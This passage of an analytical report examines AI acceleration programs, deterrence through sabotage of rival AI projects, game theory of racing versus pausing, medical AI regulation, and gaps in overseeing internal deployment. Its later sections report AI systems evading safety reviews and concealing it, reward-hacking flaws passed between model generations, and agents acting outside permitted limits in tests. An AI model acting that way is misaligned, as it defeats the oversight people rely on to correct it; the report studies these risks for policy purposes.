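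Fearon makes the most detailed case against this. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AI could undo that only by making possible either a first strike that leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. He considers both very unlikely.

A first strike must succeed against every target. Suppose a country has 100 well-hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. If the chance for each is 99.9 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. The attacker could not be sure of these probabilities either, because better AI can improve a simulation but the attacker could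 never rehearse the whole operation against real forces.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys or move launchers at random. Against a missile shield, it can use weapons that change course in flight, or deliver bombs without missiles, for instance by hiding small ones in the enemy's country. Fearon points out that Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

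Fearon does not claim to have ruled out every way AI could defeat these precautions, such as by controlling the minds of enemy leaders, but he objects that nobody can plan sensibly if AI may have any power that the laws of physics allow. His argument is weaker if an acceleration in AI development gives the leading country new weapons before the defender can respond. Still, the leading country would need time to build its sensors and interceptors, while the defender could take some countermeasures, such as dispersing launchers, fairly quickly.

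On balance, even a successful acceleration program is unlikely to give a country a strategic monopoly over other well-armed nuclear states, for the reason Fearon gives. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers over vital interests to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the side with better forces. This argument applies much less to a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally prepared to use them on its behalf. A country with the lead in AI could also win disputes over territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. Subnuclear dominance therefore remains possible, and many governments would consider it a serious concern.

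### Power from adoption

Some scholars of technology think a country gains more power by using a general-purpose technology such as AI throughout its economy than by being first to build the best version. Ding developed this theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argued that the United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries more by spreading better machinery and engineering skills across many industries than by leading in new inventions.

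Ding's earlier study of China explains why adoption takes so much work. A company that trains general models does not have every hospital's records or every factory's data, so it must cooperate with the organizations that hold them. Ding also expects most of the momentum to come from civilian customers, because the civilian economy has many more uses for AI than an army does.

General-purpose technologies have usually spread slowly. Electric power spread through manufacturing only after other inventions had made it practical, including the steam turbine, which arrived about ten years after the dynamo. Ding and Dafoe concluded that AI would take decades to spread effectively if it followed the same pattern. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products.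 They also expect the economic effects to take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly.

Wider adoption could outweigh a lead in models. Suppose one country's model raises output by 20 per cent wherever people use it, but they use it in only a tenth of its economy. A rival's older model raises output by 10 per cent, but people use it in six-tenths of the rival's economy. The leader's total output rises by 2 per cent and the rival's by 6 per cent. While that difference in adoption lasts, the rival gains more from AI despite having the worse model.

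On this view, sector use is the more strategic category. Once a model has spread abroad, it gives the country that developed it little edge, but that country's trained nurses, reorganized warehouses and better-run factories stay at home. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, the benefits of adoption can therefore be more national than the technology. Fearon thinks that even in war, the largest effects of AI may come from making the arms industry much more efficient, which would depend more on a country's politics and organization than on its AI.

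The main weakness of the diffusion view is that it relies on evidence from past technologies, which could not help with their own adoption. A dynamo could not redesign a factory around electric motors, whereas an advanced AI system might plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to take over so much work that a country's economic power will depend on the quality of its models and the number of chips it has to run them. If they are right, an acceleration program could also shorten adoption, perhaps from decades to years.

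Even very capable systems would not remove every delay, though. A hospital that wants to reorganize its wards has to persuade doctors, satisfy regulators and decide who will pay. These decisions involve conflicting interests, which Fearon argues no amount of intelligence can eliminate. A leader that could not persuade its own hospitals and factories to change would get little economic benefit from a six-month lead, although it might still be able to use that lead in cyberspace.

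Governments therefore have reason to worry about acceleration programs even if a decisive advantage is unlikely, but they would give up a lot by treating all AI as part of the same race. A country that restricted ordinary uses of AI to slow the race could lose the gains that matter most on the diffusion view, while its rivals kept adopting AI in their hospitals, ports and factories.

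## Why rival states might act before a program succeeds

A state may act against a rival without being certain that the rival's lead in AI would be decisive. If it expects to become much weaker than the rival soon, it has to compare its prospects in a conflict now with what the rival would allow it later. To avoid a conflict, the leading state could promise not to abuse its future strength, but the weaker state may have no good reason to believe that promise.

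### Promises that a stronger state could break

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because fighting is costly, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. It gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, where both prefer a deal to war but one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. The paper argues that a commitment problem, rather than the growth of a rival's power in itself, explains why a declining state might rationally start a preventive war.

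Suppose that states A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as influence over a region, and that only A is running an acceleration program. If they fought today, each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole stake, and the conflict would cost each side 0.20. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.30.

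If A's program succeeds, B's chance of winning falls to 5 per cent. A could then expect 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 from fighting, so it would concede at most 0.25. B does better than that by fighting now. If B waited, it might not get even the 0.25. It would expect 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 from fighting later, so A could offer it almost nothing.

A would prefer to avoid this. If A could commit to leaving B 0.40 permanently, it would keep 0.60, twice what it expects from a war today, and B would also be better off. But once A became strong, it could get at least 0.75 by breaking its promise. B knows this, so it would reject the offer even if A's current leaders were sincere.

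In general, B has this motive when its chance of prevailing will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from conflict. In the example, the fall is 0.45 and the combined loss is 0.40, so a fairly small change in either figure can reverse the result.

| Case | B's later chance | Cost to each side | Value to B of fighting now | Most A would concede later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful acceleration program | 5% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
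| Smaller shift in power | 15% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Costlier conflict | 5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Better hospitals | 49% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The calculation assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their average gain, and can divide the stake in any proportion. It also assumes that a conflict today would settle the matter permanently, so that A could not restart its program afterwards, and that A gives B no compensation beforehand. If A gave B slightly more than 0.05 in advance, and B expected to get the full 0.25 later, B would prefer peace. A would have to give something it could not take back once it was dominant, which rules out most territory and many kinds of access.

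Uncertainty also weakens the motive to act. If B thinks the program has only an even chance of success, and that the odds will stay as they are if it fails, the most B can expect on average from waiting is 0.475, midway between 0.25 if the program succeeds and 0.70 if it fails. B may therefore wait while the program looks speculative and feel much more pressure to act once it seems to be working.

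The table includes better hospitals because they also make a country stronger. A healthier workforce is more productive, and over many years that could pay for a larger army. But if AI in A's hospitals lowers B's chance of prevailing from 50 to 49 per cent, the worst deal B might later have to accept would still leave it with about 0.29. A could make up the difference of 0.01 with a minor trade concession, and B could meanwhile buy similar software for its own hospitals. The theory that adoption decides which countries become great powers implies that sector use could shift the balance a great deal over decades. But a slow shift gives a rival time to adopt the technology itself and to renegotiate, whereas a successful acceleration program might not.

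### Why superintelligence makes the problem worse

States keep many promises to weaker states, partly because other countries can punish them for breaking treaties. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that this check would disappear if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition nobody could then seriously punish it for breaking agreements it made when it was weaker. The essay gives a more than 50 per cent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. That looks too high if the rival is a well-armed nuclear state, but the rival's motive to attack depends on what it expects, which could be wrong.

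The same essay argues that superintelligence in another country's hands would not in itself be unacceptable, because a rival would far prefer a guaranteed share of the resulting wealth to the risk of nuclear war. The difficulty is guaranteeing that share. One suggestion is better lie detection, so that leaders could prove they meant to keep a treaty, but their sincerity would not bind their successors. Another is to build the AI so that it refuses to help its own country disempower others. That would come closer to solving the commitment problem, but the rival would have to confirm that the AI had this restriction and that its owner could not later train it away.

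Nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive. If a war did each side damage equal to the value of the entire stake, fighting now would be worth −0.50 to B, worse than giving up everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

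A state in that position would look for something less damaging than war. Sabotage that did very little damage to either side would easily meet the condition in the example, if it worked. The best-known proposal for managing the rivalry is therefore about sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that a leader in AI might gain a strategic monopoly, but they expect rivals to prevent this by disabling the leader's project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and if every state expected this, none would try.

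A state that builds a vastly more powerful AI threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control of the AI, and threatens everyone, including itself, if it loses control. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene whether or not it expects the leader to keep control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state might gain a monopoly or lose control through AI research that runs without people, which makes that research an obvious target.

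MAIM is meant to leave ordinary AI alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hospitals, banks and logistics firms could keep using their AI even during a crisis. Intelligence agencies would in effect have to distinguish acceleration programs from AI for general use, and a mistake could lead to an attack on another country's territory.

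A state's response could escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, for example by making months of computation produce a disappointing model. If covert sabotage failed, it could turn to larger cyberattacks, and finally to missile strikes or other physical attacks on the data centres. Each step is harder to deny and more likely to provoke retaliation than the one before.

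Hendrycks and colleagues believe this arrangement could be stable, but only if states take precautions. They say states should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should also build AI data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and give rivals some information about the work inside, perhaps by having an AI system inspect the code and report only whether the project complies. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals could easily find its data centres and would have strong reasons to attack them.

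### Seeing a program in time

A state can credibly threaten to stop dangerous projects only if it can recognize them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this will be much harder than MAIM assumes. A foreign government can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than American developers of leading models, so officials had little warning from its hardware.

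Automated research makes hardware an even poorer guide. A developer can move chips from serving hospitals to running experiments without changing anything a satellite could see. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate only within a wide range how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information and might mistake a modest speedup for the start of a runaway lead.

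AI Frontiers describes two ways American officials could misjudge a rival's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and order an attack. Or they might overlook a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Both mistakes are more likely because a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can decide what to do. There is also a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work at or near the front of the field, some at several sites. Espionage can itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who can find out how far a laboratory has got can probably steal its methods too.

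Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that their proposal already includes inspections and other kinds of transparency. Spies may also learn more than outside observers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that a state with a few people inside its rival's leading project would have a decent idea of the project's capabilities and plans. This is plausible for a project that employs thousands of people, but less so for one that has handed most of its research to AI systems and restricted access to a small group.

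Honest disclosure could be difficult even for a state that wants to calm its rival. Fearon's example of private information is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how good its army was, but Fearon explains that it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have reduced its chances. Similarly, evidence detailed enough to show that an AI laboratory's methods are harmless might also help a rival copy them.

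### Where the line would be

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a nuclear attack as the clear red line that makes mutual assured destruction (MAD) work, and finds the comparison with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) unconvincing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, also treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as basic conditions of deterrence. It argues that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

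Unlike a missile strike, the automation of AI research happens gradually. If AI leads a quarter of a laboratory's work this year and half of it next year, no particular day marks the start of a bid for dominance. States could agree on a limit, such as a maximum share of research compute for experiments designed by AI, but they would have to choose the number somewhat arbitrarily and then measure it in a foreign company. A vague limit can still deter, since a cautious state might stay well clear of it, but vagueness is more dangerous here because the other side has to decide when to attack.

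RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this objection and a more basic one, that nobody would believe the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that if one of them reached superintelligence before the attack, it could use its new capabilities to prevent it. A state that believed this would have a reason to go faster, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

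The RAND objection is strongest against a threat to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but a state might need to disrupt only a few large training runs to slow a program down. Such a delay, however, is worth much less than the permanent settlement in the worked example. Suppose a leader's research runs at ten times today's pace and an attack stops it for a month. A rival still working at today's pace gains one month of ordinary progress on the leader, but the leader still has its software and gains several times as much in the month after it restarts. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, and the target would be better defended each time.

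*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. If so, governments have to prepare for such threats even if they reject MAIM as a policy. The commitment problem supports the paper's premise but doesn't show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

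### How a mistake could start a war

Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the problem states face when attacking first brings a large advantage. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot.

A large enough advantage from striking first can prevent a peaceful agreement from holding. Suppose again that each side would lose 0.20 by fighting, but that whichever strikes first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Striking first is then worth 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 to either state. No division of a stake worth 1 can give both sides 0.55, so at least one always has an incentive to attack. Both would still be better off with an agreement than with a war, but they could not enforce it. If the first to strike had only a 60 per cent chance of winning, striking would be worth 0.40,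 and an even split, worth 0.50 to each side, would hold.

Cyberweapons might create this kind of first-strike advantage, because an attacker could disable the systems that the defender needs for its own attack. According to AI Frontiers, each government might then expect the other to attack if it believes superintelligence is close, so each would consider attacking first, knowing that the other is thinking the same way. The RAND analysts feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

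Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of MAD backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able and ready to strike first. He proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, monitor it closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to damage, by dispersing, hiding and defending data centres and by improving cybersecurity.

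MAIM and Mazarr's plan disagree about where to put a data centre to help keep the peace. MAIM favours a remote, visible site that rivals can threaten, while Mazarr's plan favours a site protected from such threats. Each precaution would alarm a government that followed the other doctrine, since a state that intended to run an acceleration program without interference would also build a hidden, fortified data centre.

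Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a scientific advance and a practical advantage. If he is right, B's chance of prevailing never falls quickly enough to justify a war, and a promise not to attack is easy to keep. If automated research produced a sudden leap, the promises he proposes would have the same commitment problem as any others. Mazarr acknowledges that one profound threshold could change everything and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality.

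On current evidence, his approach is safer. The acceleration METR reported is too small to make a lead decisive, and nobody has shown how to identify a dangerous program reliably enough to justify an attack. MAIM is more persuasive as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping peace.

### If nobody agrees to stop

In a 2025 scenario study, Amadori and colleagues modelled how rapid AI development might change relations between states if no international agreement prevented dangerous development. They assume that access to AI capabilities matters far more than any other factor. In their scenario, once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Superpowers understand this and give their own programs heavy funding and strong protection against foreign spies.

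The study describes three ways such a race could end. If the leader's research is predictable or clearly visible to its rivals, they realize they will lose everything unless they act, so they attack and start a highly destructive war. If no rival stops the program, the AI eventually becomes powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. But if that AI escapes human control, humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

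Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to see into each other's data centres so that they do not attack out of ignorance. In this study, Amadori and colleagues suggest that a clear view could instead convince a rival to attack. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the rival sees. A rival would be reassured to see that a laboratory is observing a limit, but not that its research is accelerating uncontrollably. Transparency is therefore likely to help most when it comes with a limit on the program.

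Assuming that one factor decides everything makes the scenarios clearer but also more extreme. It makes little allowance for model theft, compute shortages, a limit on software progress or a nuclear deterrent that survives. The study is best read as an account of what follows if the strongest claims about acceleration are true. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes become harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

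Middle powers, such as Canada or Germany, do badly in all three outcomes. They have little chance of winning the race and cannot force a superpower to stop on their own. They could ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. If the ally had a 50 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of managing each of the other two, the wager would have about a one-in-three chance of success (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32).

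A middle power might gain little even if its ally's program succeeded, because it would then face the commitment problem itself. Nothing could hold the ally to its promises, including a promise to respect the smaller country's sovereignty. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in an agreement that limits acceleration programs everywhere. Together they may have more influence than the study's focus on unilateral pressure suggests, since Japanese and European companies make some of the equipment that chip factories need.

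### Whether China is racing

Most of these arguments assume that two superpowers are racing to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. American officials and companies often speak of a race, but China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

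According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China find that experts there see the competition as gradual, consider adoption as important as model capability, and expect open models to win influence abroad over the long term. The AI Plus plan, which sets targets for adoption, is consistent with this view.

However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's roadmap rather than a national program, but so is OpenAI's, which still looks like an acceleration program. China's public restraint is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as AI Frontiers points out, a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress. The most reasonable conclusion is that China's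 known policy favours sector use, that some Chinese companies want to go further, and that outsiders cannot rule out a secret state effort.

China could feel threatened by an American program even if it had none of its own. In the worked example, B is not racing. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one, which would expose both countries to three risks. The United States could lose the race. The race could cause a war, perhaps over Taiwan, whose status is already disputed and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or the competitors could neglect safety and lose control of the AI, and then neither country would win.

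Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would reduce the last of these dangers, because the leader would have time to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. They also doubt that the American government would choose to use its lead to work on safety.

One proposal is for rival states to share safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing also does not rely on a promise, since a country cannot take back a safety method once its rival knows it. However, it would not remove the fear that a rival might control its AI and use it to dominate.

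### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Many people oppose a moratorium on superintelligence because they think each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel and colleagues used game theory to test this claim. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and pausing means giving safety absolute priority. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1 because extinction would be worse than victory would be good.

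The result depends on how large C is. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely if both pause, which is worth 0.50. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, but its average payoff is only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.50 when C is above about 1.6, so the state then has no incentive to cheat. If the other state is already racing, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to about 18 per cent, and it prefers to pause only if C is above 8.9.

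Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| Contest | Pausing is best if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one, where neither needs to trust the other. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust, because each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too. When one state is far ahead, it can also be stable for only the leader to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races to catch up.

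If a lead in AI is unlikely to be decisive between nuclear powers, the loser keeps part of the value, and the thresholds fall. The belief that the winner will take everything therefore helps make a race rational. A government that exaggerates the prize to win support for its program also gives its rival a reason to start one.

The model has serious limits, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The model treats the contest as a single decision by two unified states, allows no option between racing and a complete pause, and leaves out sabotage and preventive war. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. If racing were much safer than that, C would have to be far higher to make a pause worthwhile.

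Governments' beliefs about C also matter. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, US opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership weighs losing control of AI against losing a contest with the United States.

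## What a government cannot see inside its own AI companies

A rival's spies may misjudge an acceleration program, and the government of the country where it runs can be nearly as badly informed, because a research model can do its most important work inside the company that made it. A medical AI product, by contrast, can't help anyone until it leaves the company, which usually involves a regulator, a buyer and a patient.

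### Where outsiders meet medical AI

Aidoc's tool First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary reports for radiologists to review. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had given the tool a Breakthrough designation. The designation eases the development and review of promising devices but, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out, does not clear them for sale. The FDA therefore knew about First Read while Aidoc still needed its permission to sell the tool. If the FDA clears it, hospitals will decide whether to buy it, and a radiologist who does not work for Aidoc will be able to check every draft against the X-ray. Several people outside the company will therefore have a chance to catch errors, though some will still get through.

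The FDA also sets conditions for whole types of device. On 30 November 2026 it issued final orders for two of them, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers software that analyses images from a capsule endoscope, a small camera that a patient swallows. The order puts this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets special controls against dangers such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA had first classified it this way in December 2023, almost three years before it published the order.

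These rules don't cover some clinical software, because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. According to National Law Review's summary, software that advises clinicians is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to check. It probably counts as a device if it interprets images or signals, gives urgent directions or doesn't show its reasoning.

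The FDA loosened its approach slightly in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same approach. For example, a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking history and laboratory results can avoid device requirements, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that predicting an imminent event would make it a regulated device.

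Software that drafts notes from a consultation, without diagnosing anything, would probably escape a regulator's review too. The hospital that buys it and the doctor who corrects the notes would then be the first outsiders to judge it. Their judgment is weaker protection, but the developer does not employ them and cannot stop them from complaining.

Hospitals can also build models for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks governments should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Like an AI company's internal systems, they don't come to a regulator's attention through a sale. However, they affect patients almost at once,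 and doctors can see how those patients fare.

### The same months inside a laboratory

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, Stix and colleagues report. A model that a company builds for research could remain unknown to outsiders for much longer. Suppose a company finishes training one in January. By March, employees are letting it change the company's code, run experiments and choose training data for its successor. The successor takes over the research in July, and the company starts selling a version of that model in September. Outsiders may first learn of this work in September, and they may never learn that the January model existed.

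Internal deployment is when a company uses an AI system only within its own organization. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of public release because it determines which products will exist and how soon. The paper contrasts internal deployment with the drug industry, where companies must give the FDA detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, and with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

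The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal model start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot could not do. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence of exactly what access such models had.

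Kwon and Casper trace the problem to rules designed for products, which a company first develops and then releases. These rules impose most obligations at release, but a research model may never be released. It does useful work while its developers are still changing it, so a company could describe the same activity as either research or use.

Any assessment of the model can also go out of date quickly. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on internal data every day in February and connect it to new tools. Each change might be too small to report, but by March the model could be considerably more capable. If a regulator can demand records only from companies that the rules cover, it may also lack the records it needs to find out whether a company is covered.

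### A widening gap between internal and public models

A delay before release is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, its speech generator, in late 2022 and did not make it available until early 2024. Stix and colleagues commend the company for using the early version to study safety in the meantime.

But the same delay hides more progress as research speeds up. If research ran ten times as fast, outsiders who waited six months for a release would miss as much progress as now takes five years. A government that tested only public models would then plan its cyber defences around badly outdated systems. Fist and colleagues note that defenders can use new models to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same capabilities. The US government has a 30-day early access program, but that would cover only the last month of a six-month delay.

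Companies may also have growing reasons not to release their models. A public model earns money, but it also gives rivals access to the company's best work. Stix and colleagues argue that once a model can replace AI researchers, whose labour is scarce and expensive, its owner may gain more by using it than by selling access. They point to Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and infer that it will probably not release any earlier system.

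Competition can also encourage release. Customers' fees help pay for chips, and a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival that releases its own. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, and openly released models have recently trailed the best ones by only a few months.

These are good reasons to doubt that a company could keep an ordinary lead secret for long. They apply less to a laboratory where AI does most of the research and few people can see the results, because fewer employees could take discoveries to a competitor. Hiring and product releases also won't speed up just because the research does.

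### Reviewers who fall behind

To oversee AI research, people need time to check the work and enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could deprive them of both.

Suppose a team produces 100 changes to its training code each week, and one change in 50 has a serious flaw. Reviewers read every change and catch 90 per cent of the flaws, so on average 0.2 flaws a week get through. AI then raises output eightfold to 800 changes a week, the same increase that Anthropic reported in merged code per contributor, but the reviewers still have time to read only 100. The 700 unread changes contain about 14 flaws, so about 14.2 flaws a week now get through, roughly 70 times as many as before.

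A company would not leave 700 changes unread. If an AI reviewer caught 80 per cent of the flaws in them, about three flaws a week would get through in total. That is far fewer than 14, but still 15 times the original number. This estimate also assumes that the AI reviewer doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

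Expertise is harder to replace than time. Radiologists who check First Read's drafts learned to read X-rays in medical training that did not depend on Aidoc. AI researchers learn largely by running experiments and finding out why they failed, and an acceleration program hands that work to AI. As a result, current staff may lose practice and new staff may never acquire the skill.

A flaw that reviewers miss can outlast the model that introduced it. For example, a model that writes and marks training tasks might give full marks to answers that cheat. Its successor would learn to cheat from those marks, then write and mark the tasks for the next model. Stix and colleagues add that a company would want to replace each research model as soon as it had a better one, which could leave too little time to examine either model.

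A more speculative danger is that a system learns to avoid oversight. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that rewards an AI system for improving AI research. Safety reviews slow the system down, so whenever it gets around one, it succeeds sooner and the company unknowingly rewards the evasion. If the system also learned to hide this, ordinary reviews might not reveal the problem. By April 2025 researchers had seen leading models attempt such concealment in controlled settings, but not competently. Failures of oversight already occur in tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits while being tested.

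Employees would probably notice trouble before any official did, but they might not know whom to tell. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes a company's research about ten times as fast. Some employees believe the new system threatens national security, but they don't know which officials to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. US officials have paid much more attention to AI since 2024, but a government might still learn little from worried staff unless it gave them a place to report their concerns, such as the hotline the paper proposes.

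Automated research could also make AI safer, for instance by finding flaws that people miss or testing many more safety methods. In the same scenario, the AI system suggests better ways to contain AI, but the scientists don't always understand why its ideas work, so they would have to trust the system they were trying to contain. The amount of safety work also depends on how the company chooses to use its AI. At Anthropic, safety got only a small share of the compute in the week sampled in July. Faster research may therefore produce more safety work even as that work falls further behind the rest of AI development.

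### Power in a few hands

Large abuses of power normally need many people's cooperation. An executive who wants to spy on critics needs technicians, and a president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and civil servants. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. If only a small group had access to the best systems, its opponents could not use equally capable AI to resist.

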